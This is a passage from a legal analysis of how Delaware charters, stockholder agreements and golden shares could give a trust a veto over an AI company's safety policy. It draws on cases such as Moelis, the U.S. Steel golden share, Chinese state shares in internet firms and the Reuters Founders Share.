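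Even after *Avatex* made clear how to extend a veto to mergers, not all drafters did so. In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV v. Vague* (2002), the credit-card company Juniper Financial needed more money, and the Canadian bank CIBC was ready to supply it in return for new preferred stock that ranked ahead of Benchmark's. Juniper merged a subsidiary into itself and used the merger to rewrite its charter, cutting most of what Benchmark's shares would receive first in a sale. Benchmark's vetoes covered material adverse changes to its rights and the creation of senior stock, but did not mention mergers. The Court of Chancery refused to stop the deal because it saw no reason to add words that a sophisticated investor with good lawyers had left out.

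The model charter now covers the listed acts whether the company does them "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation" or by several other routes, including conversion into another kind of entity and a move to another jurisdiction. It also gives the preferred stockholders a separate veto over almost any merger. NVCA explains that this is meant to catch deals that have no economic substance and whose only purpose is to defeat the preferred stock's terms. The notes cite *Benchmark* and *SBTS v. NRC Group Holdings*, a 2019 ruling that the vetoes did not apply to a merger that placed a new holding company above the existing company and turned the preferred into the holding company's common stock.

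Some charters have a general "no impairment" clause, which forbids the company from getting around the charter's specific terms. The NVCA model charter leaves it out. According to NVCA, Delaware courts read such clauses narrowly, and a vague catch-all mostly gives disgruntled minority investors something to sue over.

Under the merger cases, the trust's veto over changes to the company's purpose, which it holds through its one Class S share, is incomplete unless it names mergers. Otherwise, the common stockholders could approve a merger into a shell company whose charter has a weaker purpose and no Class S share. Strict construction can also keep the veto from being triggered. If the charter forbids the company to "weaken" its safety policy and the board replaces a fixed test with a more flexible one, the trust has to show that "weaken" clearly covers the change. If the court finds the clause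 unclear, it is likely to decide for the board.

### What the statutory class vote adds

The automatic class vote in section 242(b)(2) of the DGCL doesn't help stockholders in the merger cases, because it applies only to charter amendments. Even for amendments, it protects special rights only narrowly. The Fox and Snap stockholders lost when they argued that the ability to sue careless officers was one of the "powers" of their shares.

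The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that argument partly on the basis of a 1942 decision about the clay-products company W.S. Dickey. That case held that issuing new stock ranking ahead of an existing class did not change the class's rights, even though it made them worth less. NVCA's notes warn of this, so the model charter includes a separate veto over new shares.

A charter can also reduce the statutory protection by letting a majority of all the voting stock increase a class's authorised shares without that class's separate vote. Venture investors often want this for common stock, so that common stockholders can't block a financing. If the same language covered Class S, the majority could authorise a hundred more Class S shares, and the board could issue them to a friendly holder who would outvote the trust.

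Another risk is making the special share a series within a larger class. Under the statute, a series votes separately only if an amendment harms the series but not the whole class. If it harms the whole class, the series votes with the rest of the class and can be outvoted. The NVCA advises drafters to state clearly whether they are creating a class or a series.

### Why the vetoes end at an IPO

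Almost all of these vetoes are temporary, because the preferred stock normally converts into common stock when the company sells shares to the public in a "qualified" IPO, which must meet conditions such as a minimum price and size. Tech Alpharetta (2021), in a workshop guide for founders, explains that the public buys common stock and is unlikely to want it if earlier investors keep shares with superior rights. Baker Donelson adds that the model charter now has an option to treat a direct listing the same way. In a direct listing, a company's shares start trading without the usual underwritten sale.

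Conversion removes the vetoes without any vote to repeal them. Under the model charter, the rights of a preferred share end when it converts, except for the right to receive common stock and any unpaid dividends. The protective provisions apply only while an agreed number of preferred shares remain outstanding, and none remain after the IPO. Most of the promises in the model investors' rights agreement also end immediately before the IPO.

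This suits investors who aim to make money. Once the shares trade on a market, investors who dislike what the company does can generally sell after an initial waiting period. Kaplan and Strömberg's finding that investors give up control in very successful companies fits this pattern.

The vetoes can also end earlier, because charters commonly let a majority of the preferred convert the whole class to common stock at any time. In *Greenmont Capital Partners v. Mary's Gone Crackers* (2012), Greenmont held Series B stock in a food company and had a veto over changes to that series' rights. When a majority of all the preferred voted to convert the whole class, Greenmont objected that this took its veto away. The Court of Chancery allowed the conversion because the charter had always provided for it and the veto did not clearly cover it. The model charter also includes a sample "pay-to-play" clause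 that converts some or all of an investor's preferred stock if the investor doesn't put enough money into a later round.

Delaware law does not require a special class of stock to end at an IPO. Publicly traded companies such as Fox and Snap have several classes of common stock with different voting rights. A trust's share would survive a listing if the charter gave no one the power to convert it, but underwriters and new investors might press the trust to give it up before the listing. The trust could refuse more easily if it had no shares to sell in the offering.

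## Whether a Delaware charter can subject business decisions to stockholder consent

Venture investors' vetoes mostly concern shares, mergers and money. A veto over an AI company's safety policy would cover how the company operates, which section 141(a) leaves to the board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the charter. No Delaware court seems to have ruled on a charter that uses this exception to protect a safety policy. The best evidence on how far the exception goes comes from a long lawsuit that ended in January 2026 and concerned the investment bank Moelis & Company.

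### What the statute lets a charter do

Under the second sentence of Section 141(a), if the charter limits the board's authority, the persons named in the charter exercise the board's powers and perform its duties to the extent the charter provides. So the statute allows a charter to let someone other than the directors make business decisions.

A charter could give a trust a veto under section 102(b)(1), as a limit on the directors' powers, or under section 151(a), as a special right of the trust's stock. A careful drafter would probably rely on both. The two sections differ when the holder wants to require the board to act, such as by recommending a particular candidate. Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, thinks special stock probably could not include that kind of promise, so the drafter would have to rely on section 102(b)(1).

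A clause under section 102(b)(1) must not be "contrary to the laws of this State". In *Sterling v. Mayflower Hotel* (1952), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that a charter may not violate a statute, or a public policy that the courts have settled or that is implicit in the DGCL. The court has more recently emphasized the section's breadth, calling it "broadly enabling" in 2020 and saying in 2021 that, within this limit, a charter could contain "virtually any provision" related to the corporation's governance.

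### Power without money

*Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966) shows that a share can carry voting power with almost no financial rights. The Cohen and Lehrman families owned the supermarket company Giant Food. Each family had its own class of stock, which elected two directors, so the board could deadlock. To break ties, the families amended the charter to create a third class with a single share and issued it to the company's lawyer. The share elected a fifth director. It paid no dividends, and if the company was liquidated, the holder would receive only its $10 par value.

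The arrangement worked until 1964, when the lawyer sided with the Cohens to make himself president of the company. Lehrman sued, arguing that the share was an illegal voting trust (a device that separates the votes of stock from its ownership) and that it took management away from the directors.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the share. It found that section 151(a) did not require voting stock to have a real stake in profits. In a passage that Laster quotes, the court also accepted that directors may not delegate their duty to manage the company. It saw no violation because any delegation came from the stockholders, through the charter.

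The case settles that a trust's share needs no economic value. It is weaker authority for a veto over business decisions, because Giant's special share only elected a director, who had to act through board votes and owed duties to the company. Both families had also agreed to create the share, whereas investors who join an AI company later may not have wanted the trust's veto.

### The Moelis agreement

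Ken Moelis founded his investment bank in 2007 and took it public in April 2014. The day before the shares began trading, the bank signed an agreement with him and three entities he controlled. The agreement barred the board from approving any of eighteen kinds of action, or a plan for one, without his prior written consent.

Some of these consent rights were structural, meaning that they concerned the company's ownership, its shares or its governing documents. Others were operational and concerned how the bank did business. The eighteen divide roughly as follows:

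| Structural | Operational |
|---|---|
| Issuing shares with at least 3% of the votes | Borrowing more than $20 million |
| Issuing any preferred stock | Investing more than $20 million |
| Adopting a takeover defence known as a rights plan | Entering a new business that needs more than $20 million |
| Amending the charter or bylaws | Appointing or removing senior officers |
| Amending the agreement of the partnership that ran the business | Adopting the annual budget and business plan |
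| Paying dividends | Signing or changing material contracts |
| Merging or selling the company | Dealing with insiders |
| Liquidating or entering bankruptcy | Starting or settling material lawsuits |
| | Changing the company's name |
| | Changing its tax or financial year |

The agreement also let Ken Moelis choose candidates for a majority of the board. The board had to nominate them, recommend them to stockholders, fill any seat they vacated with his new choice, and keep itself to eleven seats. He could also place a proportionate number of his designees on every committee.

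He kept these rights as his share of the votes fell from 96.8% after the IPO to 40.4% by the time of the 2024 ruling, when he owned about 6.5% of the equity. A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023, arguing that the agreement violated section 141(a).

### The February 2024 ruling

The bank defended the founder's agreement by arguing that every contract limits a board. A company that promises to buy only from one supplier can't buy from another, and nobody thinks this violates section 141(a). The bank argued that if the court struck down the agreement, the court would have no principled way to uphold ordinary contracts.

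In *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) rejected that argument on 23 February. After reviewing the earlier cases, he distinguished commercial contracts from contracts that govern a company internally. The agreement was clearly the second kind, because it did not accompany a commercial deal, had no end date and gave its rights to the founder.

He then applied a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). In that case, six stockholders had agreed that the eight directors they had chosen would vote as a block, and that an arbitrator would decide if seven of the eight could not agree. The Court of Chancery refused to enforce the arrangement because it removed "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgment.

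Ken Moelis's eighteen consent rights failed the same test. The judge considered them together and concluded that the directors could manage the bank only as far as Moelis, its founder, permitted. The bank objected that he could only block the board's decisions, not order it to act. The judge rejected this argument because a board that needs approval for nearly every decision is like managers who submit proposals to their superiors. The judge also struck down the duties to recommend Moelis's candidates and fill vacancies with them, the cap on the board's size, and the committee seats. Moelis could still name candidates and have the company nominate them.

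The Delaware Supreme Court had already struck down a narrower restriction in *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), where a takeover defence barred newly elected directors from withdrawing it for six months. The restriction limited the board in only one respect, but the court held it invalid because it was not in the charter and affected a possible sale of the company.

In the passage of the Moelis ruling that matters most for a trust, near the end of the introduction, Laster wrote that Ken Moelis could have achieved the "vast majority" of what he wanted through the charter. Even in 2024, the board could have issued him new preferred stock with similar rights, perhaps as "a single golden share". The terms of that share would have counted as part of the charter and so satisfied section 141(a).

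A board can quickly give a trust a golden share only if the charter already authorises the board to set the share's terms. STAAR Surgical, a medical company, issued preferred stock with extra votes to its chief executive, although its charter did not let the board grant voting rights. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1990 that the votes had no legal effect.

### The legislature steps in

Many public companies had similar agreements with their founders or early investors, so the ruling alarmed their lawyers. In June 2024, the Delaware legislature passed a law that let companies give stockholders such rights in exchange for something of value, according to Olshan's *Law360 Reports on Delaware Supreme Court Case to Protect DGCL*.

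The new section 122(18) lets a company make these contracts "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (2024) that a contract may prohibit specified actions or require one or more persons or bodies to approve them first. The other party must be a current or prospective stockholder, or someone who owns stock through an intermediary. The board sets the minimum the company must receive in return, which can be just the stockholder's promise to do or not do something.

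Under Section 122(18), a term in a stockholder agreement is unenforceable against the company if it conflicts with the company's charter or, with one exception, would be unlawful in a charter. So a stockholder agreement can't give a trust a veto that no charter could contain.

The legislature exempted lawsuits already pending, so the courts had to finish the Moelis case under the old rules. Meanwhile, the Court of Chancery struck down similar terms at two other companies.

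### What the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2026

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed, in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor, because the pension fund had waited almost nine years to sue. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* explains that the court applied a three-year limit that began when the agreement was signed, and did not treat the arrangement as a continuing violation. The fund's lawyers also lost a $6 million fee award as a result of the reversal.

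Delay is no defence if an act is void, so the court first had to decide whether the agreement was void or only voidable. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, a challenger who claims an act is void has to show that the company had no lawful means of reaching the same result. The court agreed with the bank that each of the disputed terms could have gone into the charter under sections 102(b)(1) and 141(a). The agreement was therefore at most voidable, and the fund's delay barred the claim.

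The decision is limited in scope. The court expressly declined to say whether the agreement itself violated section 141(a). Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) adds that the court also avoided ruling on the substance of the new section 122(18). The court also did not have an actual charter with these eighteen rights before it.

But the court needed its view of charters to reach its result. If the DGCL had barred a charter from containing one of the disputed terms, that term might have been void, and the delay would not have saved it. Lower courts are likely to follow that view, as Laster did in June 2026 when he approved the settlement over the insurance founders' agreement.

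### Charter, contract or bylaw

A company has three places to put a veto, and since 2024 two of them have had clear statutory support.

| | Charter | Stockholder agreement | Bylaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Sections 102(b)(1), 141(a) and 151(a) | Section 122(18) | Doubtful, because section 141(a) makes no exception for bylaws |
| Who adopts it | Board and stockholders, or the board alone if it already has power to set the terms of new stock | The board and a current or prospective stockholder | Stockholders, or directors if the charter lets them |
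| Who can change it | Board and stockholders, plus the holder if it has a class vote | The parties to the contract | Stockholders, or directors if the charter lets them |
| Main weakness for a trust | A merger may remove it if the clause doesn't cover mergers | Conflicting charter terms override it | A majority can repeal it |

One advantage of the contract is that a trust that signs it can refuse to give up its veto, because every party must agree to an amendment unless the contract provides otherwise. The statute always allows a charter to be amended, and a clause that barred its own amendment would be invalid. However, as Laster notes, a class vote on charter amendments gives nearly the same protection.

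A contract ranks below the charter, which is a serious weakness. If a trust has a contractual veto over the safety policy but no class vote, the board and a majority of stockholders could amend the charter to say that the board alone decides the policy, and the trust could no longer enforce its veto against the company. To prevent this, the contract would also need to restrict charter amendments, and the trust might have to rush to court to stop one. A class of stock that can veto changes to its own charter clause is safer.

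The statute also lets the company agree to require approval from someone other than the contracting stockholder. An investor could sign an agreement that gives a nonprofit a veto over the safety policy, even if the nonprofit owns no shares. But the investor and the company could probably remove the veto later without the nonprofit's consent, unless the agreement gave the nonprofit rights of its own.

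Bylaws are the least promising place for a consent requirement. Law firms still advise that a stockholder-proposed bylaw restricting the board is invalid, noting that section 122(18) covers only contracts for which the company receives something. Laster suggests that the 2026 test may have weakened their reasoning, because a charter could contain the same restriction and the bylaw would therefore not be void. Even if he is right, a bylaw that stockholders can repeal gives a trust little protection from them.

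### Testing the hard case

Charters routinely grant vetoes over mergers and the issuing of new shares, and nobody seriously doubts that they can, but vetoes over product releases, research or safety rules are rare. The golden share at U.S. Steel, which gives the American government a say over some operations, is one of the few in effect.

The argument that a charter may include a safety veto is fairly strong. The statute lets a charter limit the board's management of the business, and it doesn't distinguish structural decisions from operational ones. The eighteen rights in the Moelis case covered matters such as the annual budget, senior appointments, new lines of business and material contracts. At an AI company, a holder with those rights could refuse to fund a training run, block a contract for computing power or reject a new head of research. A right to stop the company from loosening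 one policy leaves the board much more freedom, so it would be odd for Delaware law to forbid it while allowing the broader rights.

The pension fund had argued that even a charter could require consent only for major corporate actions and could not intrude on how directors deliberate. Laster infers from what the Supreme Court left out that it saw no problem with the close control the eighteen rights gave. He drew that inference in a case where both sides wanted him to approve their settlement. A later court could decide that nobody had properly tested the point.

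#### Powers that belong to the board

Some judges have suggested that directors have core duties that no charter can take away. In *Jones Apparel v. Maxwell Shoe* (2004), Leo Strine, then a Court of Chancery judge, upheld a charter clause about the date that determines which stockholders may act. He warned that a clause could be invalid if it intruded more seriously on the board's authority, for example on its role in approving mergers and charter amendments.

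This threatens a safety veto less than it may seem to, because Strine's examples are structural decisions, for which the DGCL requires the board to act before the stockholders do. The statute sets no such procedure for releasing a model or revising a safety policy. In any case, a consent right preserves the board's role, since nothing changes unless the directors want the change too. The 2026 decision also weakened the idea of core duties, because the eighteen rights covered mergers and charter amendments.

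A company can reduce the remaining doubt by requiring consent only after the board has acted. In 2024 Laster objected that Ken Moelis's rights stopped the board from approving a plan without asking him first. A charter could instead let the directors debate and adopt a looser policy, but bar the company from carrying it out until the trust consents. The 2023 model venture charter takes a similar approach to mergers.

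#### What happens to the directors' duties

The directors might honestly believe that releasing a model would be best for the company, while the trust refuses to relax the test that the model failed. Under the older cases, a contract could not force directors to act against their fiduciary duties. Goosehead Insurance's revised agreement addresses this conflict by letting the board override the founders when the board's duties require it.

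A veto in the charter may not need such an exception. Laster reasons that the directors' duties come from their power to manage the company, so a charter that limits the power also limits the duties. On this view, directors who respect the trust's refusal do nothing wrong. He found support in the Supreme Court's conclusion that a charter could require the board to recommend the founder's candidates, although directors normally have a duty to give stockholders their honest view. The court didn't explain how such a requirement fits with that duty.

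The directors would still owe their usual duties in every decision the clause leaves to them, such as whether to ask for consent and whether to keep the model off the market for other reasons.

Another view is that fiduciary duties move to whoever receives the power. The pension fund relied on a 1970 article by Ernest Folk, the law professor who led the drafting of Delaware's modern corporate statute, and a 2008 article by two Delaware lawyers. They argued that a charter can take managerial power from directors only by giving it to people who accept the duties that come with it. The second sentence of section 141(a) gives this argument some support because it mentions "powers and duties".

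The Supreme Court neither adopted nor explicitly rejected the argument. If a later court accepted it, a trust that refused consent might have to justify the refusal as being in the interests of the company and its stockholders. The trust could reply that it does not manage the company and only holds a veto, as many preferred stockholders do. That reply is stronger for a narrow veto than for one covering most of the company's decisions.

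#### Public policy and the size of the veto

A charter can't require a company to break the law. If a new statute required developers to give a regulator early access to a model, and the safety policy forbade access before certain tests were complete, the trust could not use its veto to keep that rule in force. Apart from such conflicts, a safety veto does not seem to offend any Delaware public policy, since preventing a company from lowering its own standards is no stranger than preventing it from borrowing $20 million.

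Ken Moelis's rights failed in 2024 because the judge thought that together they left the bank without a real board. The judge now reads the 2026 decision to mean that a court need not consider the combined effect of several vetoes if they are in the charter. The text of section 141(a) supports this reading, since it lets a charter transfer the board's powers as well as restrict them. But no Delaware court seems to have enforced a charter that let a holder with no economic stake block most of what a company does.

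A drafter who wants to stay away from that limit should name the decisions that need consent. A clause covering "any decision affecting safety" could apply to nearly everything an AI company does, including its hiring and its choice of customers. Instead of striking the clause down, a court applying strict construction could read it narrowly, and the trust might lose its veto over the decision it cared about most.

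## State vetoes over operations at U.S. Steel and Chinese internet companies

In June 2025, U.S. Steel issued the American government a golden share that gives it more control over business operations than the British shares did, including vetoes over plant closures, prices and pay. Chinese state investors hold small stakes in internet companies, with rights that extend to what the platforms publish. These arrangements are probably the closest existing parallels to a veto over how an AI company tests and releases its models.

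The American government, which had never owned U.S. Steel, obtained the golden share as a condition of letting Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, buy the business. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that checks foreign takeovers for security risks. President Trump ordered a second review and changed the decision on 13 June. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (White House, 2025), prohibits the deal unless the companies sign a national security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". The agreement included the golden share. Nippon completed the purchase five days later, so the veto restrains a single owner rather than a majority of scattered stockholders.

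### Ten actions that need consent

U.S. Steel's golden share is one share of Class G preferred stock. Friedman and colleagues note that the government can't transfer it. The government can remove the one director it appoints. Article VI of the June 2025 charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces, lists ten items that need the government's written consent. The table splits the item on plant closures into two entries because their dates differ.

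| Action that needs consent | Time limit | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or waiving any part of the charter | None | Changes that the security agreement provides for |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or moving its legal home out of the United States | None | None |
| Cutting, waiving or delaying the investments listed in the charter | None | Depends on the company getting permits quickly |
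| Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works | Until 18 June 2027 | Temporary idling; force majeure (events outside the company's control) |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | Until 18 June 2035 | The same |
| Departing from the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade actions | None | None |
| Making a material acquisition of an American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | None | None |
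| Selling at average spot prices below 85% of a market index over six months | None | None |
| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | None | Finance from Japanese state lenders on commercial terms; help for research in Japan |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | Until 18 June 2030 | None |
| Making material changes to how it sources raw materials and steel in the United States | None | Changes meant to benefit the company, its operations or its customers |

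Two of the items work more like orders than vetoes because they require consent for inaction. U.S. Steel needs consent to depart from the departments' recommendations on trade actions, such as complaints about unfairly cheap imports. It also needs consent to delay its planned investments, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel’s Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026) puts at $10.8 billion between 2025 and 2028. A drafter can use terms like these to come close to a power to order action.

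The items also vary in how much judgement they require, and the price floor is a calculation. S&P Global (2025) put the price of hot-rolled steel at $865 a short ton in late June 2025. If the index had averaged $865 over six months, U.S. Steel would have needed consent to sell at an average price below about $735. Ali Oktay, a steel analyst at S&P Global, thought the company's existing contracts made such low prices unlikely, because it sells much of its steel at fixed or index-linked prices.

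The exception for changes intended to benefit the company makes the sourcing veto much weaker than it looks. Directors rarely make changes with any other intention, so the exception could cover almost anything. A veto over a safety policy would have the same defect if it exempted changes that the board meant as improvements.

Summaries of the share can be misleading too. Friedman and colleagues list a veto over moving production or jobs out of the country, but it is not among the ten items. The vetoes over plant closures and sourcing would apply to some such moves. The security agreement may cover others, but it is not public, according to the Congressional Research Service.

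Article VI applies whether the company acts "directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", which closes the gap that hurt the preferred stockholders in *Warner*. It also declares any act without consent "null and void ab initio, ultra vires and of no force or effect", meaning void from the start and beyond the company's powers. A court would still have to decide what remedy to give.

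### Who gives the consent

The June charter names Donald Trump. While he is president, the company needs written consent from him or someone he designates. At any other time, it needs the consent of the CFIUS monitoring agencies ("CMAs"), which are the Treasury and Commerce departments.

*US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (Associated Press, 2025) quotes the White House as saying the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is". The share's terms don't support this. Delaware courts read special rights strictly, so a later president who claimed a personal veto under those terms would probably lose.

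The difference may matter little in practice. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to work on CFIUS reviews, told S&P Global that the agencies ultimately report to the president. Still, two departments that must agree on a written decision are likely to move more slowly than one person.

The charter also limits whom Trump can designate. It disqualifies three named people and anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management earlier in 2025. The company evidently saw a risk that an opponent could end up with the veto. A charter that gives a trust a veto could similarly bar competitors or large investors from becoming trustees.

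On 20 November 2025, in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), Trump stated that he held the golden share and that the government must closely monitor the company's compliance with the security agreement. He designated William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise the share's consent powers, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the Class G director. Both appointments last while the men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The companies had announced that the seat would go to an independent director. Shapiro is presumably independent of Nippon, but he works for the government that holds the veto.

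The June text was the fifth version of U.S. Steel's charter and the letter refers to a sixth, so the company had rewritten its charter within about five months of the deal. The June text required the government's consent for any amendment that the security agreement didn't already provide for, which means the government could have blocked most changes.

### The Granite City plant

Granite City Works is a steel plant in southern Illinois, near St. Louis. U.S. Steel shut down one of the plant's two blast furnaces in 2019 and the other in 2023, after which the plant processed steel slabs made elsewhere. In early September 2025, less than three months after the Nippon deal closed, U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing slabs there too. WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reports that the company wanted to concentrate on its plants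 in Pennsylvania and Indiana, and promised not to lay off the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned of the plan and phoned U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt. According to Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, Lutnick told Burritt that he wouldn't allow the work to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. Lutnick later called the idea of paying people at an idle plant "nonsense".

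On 19 September the company reversed its decision without giving reasons. Associated Press' *U.S. Steel Changes Course, Will Keep Processing Raw Steel at Granite City* quotes the company's promise to keep supplying slabs "indefinitely". The White House said it had blocked the decision "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The district's congresswoman, Nikki Budzinski, credited local pressure as well, in a post that Transport Topics (2025) reproduces.

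No published account describes a formal refusal of consent. Burritt said in 2026 that Trump had not vetoed the decision, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. That is compatible with the White House's version, because there is nothing to veto once a company withdraws its plan after a threat. But it means nobody tested the charter's wording. The charter required consent to "close, idle or sell" the plant before June 2027, except for a "Temporary Idling". A plant that has stopped working while its staff stay on full pay seems to be idle. U.S. Steel could have argued that the exception applied, but it withdrew its plan within days.

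In December 2025 the company decided to restart a blast furnace at Granite City, which went well beyond keeping the slab work. Burritt attributed the restart to customer demand. The restart suggests that closing the plant in November could have been a mistake, but it doesn't show that the veto made the plant viable, because the government had also raised tariffs on imported steel that year. The Congressional Research Service says that spending to keep old plants going could leave Nippon with less money for newer ways of making steel.

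By mid-2026 the government was describing its role as informal. At an event marking a year since the deal, Lutnick was asked whether the government had used the share or influenced the company indirectly, and he answered "a little bit". CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"* reports that he then indicated the government had not needed to use it, and described the approach as "noses in, fingers out". Burritt said nothing in the share stopped the company from doing what it wanted, though he conceded that closing a plant would need approval.

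The share also affected U.S. Steel's talks with its union, the United Steelworkers, whose contract came up for renewal around the start of September 2026. The two sides extended the contract for thirty days while they negotiated. In Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg Law, the law professor Alvin Velazquez argued that the union started with job protections it would normally have to bargain for. He also called the share a "wild card", because its value to workers depends on a president who may not care about unions. The share doesn't stop the company from moving work to its non-union plants, which was one of the union's main fears about Nippon. Other labour experts thought the limits on changing investment plans could make U.S. Steel more cautious about wages.

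After 18 June 2027 the government will still hold the share, but the plant-closure clause will no longer cover Granite City.

### State shares in Chinese internet companies

In China, state investors have taken stakes of about 1% in the local operating companies of several internet businesses. Officials call these special management shares. They usually give the state a board seat as well as vetoes.

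Weibo, a social-media platform, sold a state-backed investor 1% of a Beijing subsidiary in 2020 for about 10.7 million yuan, or roughly $1.5 million. Weibo has told its stockholders that the investor can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto some future fundraising and certain matters related to content decisions. In 2021 another state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing unit, which runs Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. That investor also received one of three board seats, which went to an official with a background in internet regulation. His reported powers include a say over content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms.

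Techdirt notes that TikTok disputes how far the ByteDance stake reaches, since the stake is in the Douyin subsidiary and not in the parent company or the international app. This is a fair point about the legal right, because a veto binds only the company whose founding document or shareholder agreement contains it, and the business may do the same work through another company in the group. If a trust held a veto at one subsidiary of an AI developer, for example, a sister company could be training the models.

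Outsiders know little about how the Chinese directors use their rights. Chinese regulators can already order a platform to remove material, so when a platform changes its content, it's hard to tell whether the share influenced the change. The board seat may be useful mainly because it lets the state hear about decisions and object before the company announces them.

A government stake doesn't always come with a veto. When the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A public stake in an AI company would give the government a veto only if the terms included one.

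### Monitoring and discretion

The holder of a veto can block a decision only if they know about it. At Granite City, U.S. Steel seems to have told the workers before Lutnick heard of the plan, and none of the accounts mentions a request for consent. He still had time to act, because work was not due to stop until November and a plant with 800 workers can't close without people noticing. An AI company, however, could lower the pass mark on a safety test with only a few employees knowing, and release the model the same week.

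The government has its own sources of information about U.S. Steel, so it doesn't have to depend on the news. The security agreement requires a committee of three independent directors, who supervise compliance and report to both the board and the government. According to CBS News, a U.S. Steel director also reports directly to Lutnick. Kimmitt can call on the Commerce Department's staff. A trust with a single share would have none of this unless the charter or a contract gave it access to test results and the people who run the tests.

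Article VI defines when the company must ask for consent, but it doesn't list the grounds on which Trump may refuse. He could reject a plant closure on security grounds, to save jobs before an election, or to get something unrelated in return. The European Court ruled against France's golden share in Elf-Aquitaine partly because it gave the government this kind of discretion.

The government's influence has already gone beyond the ten items. Lutnick said that when the company thinks about cuts, officials talk with it about growing instead, and that the answer "has always been more production, more employment, more growth". Article VI does not give the government a general right to demand growth. But a company that expects to need the government's consent later has a reason to please it now, even on matters outside the list.

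Trustees could use a narrow safety veto in the same way, for example by asking for better security before they agree to a new test. This might make the company safer, but investors could reasonably object to a power that nobody had written down. A veto holder with wide discretion is also easier to win over. A president who wants jobs and investment might accept a plant closure in exchange for a new mill elsewhere, while a trust with a single purpose has less to trade.

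U.S. Steel also had reasons to back down that had little to do with the charter. The government sets the tariffs that Burritt called a "game changer" for the company, and Trump's order allows Nippon to own U.S. Steel only while the security agreement is obeyed. A trust would have no comparable leverage, so a board that disagreed with it would be more likely to test the wording in court.

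## Founders and trust shares at Reuters and The Economist

Trustees hold special shares in the news agency Reuters and the weekly magazine The Economist to protect editorial independence. They are more like the holder an AI company might choose than a government is, because they have no financial stake and no public powers. The Reuters trustees can outvote an unwelcome buyer and block a sale of the news agency. At The Economist, a few specific decisions need the trustees' approval, most importantly the choice of editor.

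### From a wartime agreement to a Founders Share

Reuters adopted its principles in 1941. According to *Trust Principles*, Reuters' shareholders agreed on them with Britain's Newspaper Publishers Association, and the principles obliged Reuters and its staff to act with integrity, independence and freedom from bias. By 1953 four press organisations from Britain, Australia and New Zealand held all of Reuters' stock, and they signed a new agreement to follow the principles.

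An agreement among owners binds only the people who sign it. This became a problem when Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, so Reuters set up a separate company, now called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, to hold one special share. That company has members instead of shareholders, so a bidder can't buy it. Its members are the trustees, who are also its directors.

The Founders Share has survived several reorganisations of the company, listed in Thomson Reuters' *Deed of Mutual Covenant* (2021), a contract between the company, the share company and several press organisations. In 1998 Reuters cancelled its old voting shares and moved its owners into a new parent company, whose charter reproduced the special share's rights. When the Canadian company Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, the share company received a Founders Share in each of the two resulting parent companies. A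 year later the group returned to a single parent and cancelled one of the shares, after satisfying the trustees that their rights would be substantially preserved.

### What the principles require

The Trust Principles now have five parts:

- Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction".
- Thomson Reuters must always fully preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias.
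- Reuters must supply unbiased and reliable news to the media, businesses, governments and its other customers.
- Thomson Reuters must pay due regard to the many interests it serves besides the media.
- The company must spare no effort to develop its news and other products so that it keeps its leading position.

None of the Reuters principles defines bias or sets a test for independence, and they can conflict. A rich new owner might help Reuters keep its leading position, as the last principle requires, but also bring it under the control of one interest, which the first forbids. Trustees can then defend either accepting or rejecting the owner. An AI safety policy that also committed the company to staying at the frontier would give its board the same discretion.

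### How one share can outvote an owner

The Founders Share pays no dividend, has no claim on assets if the company closes, and ordinarily has no vote on general business. The share company can't transfer it without the board's approval. The share's voting power depends on who owns the other shares.

The first trigger is the acquisition of a 15% interest by someone the share company has not approved. The Founders Share then gains votes on every matter that comes before shareholders. The charter, reproduced in Thomson Reuters' *Form 6-K* (2018), sets the number at 100 times the total votes cast, for and against, by everyone except the unapproved buyer. The share company may cast all of these votes or none of them.

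Suppose a buyer with 40 million shares wants to replace the directors. The other shareholders cast 20 million votes for the plan and 30 million against.

| Votes, in millions | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | 40 | 0 |
| Other shareholders | 20 | 30 |
| Founders Share | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 2,060 | 3,030 |

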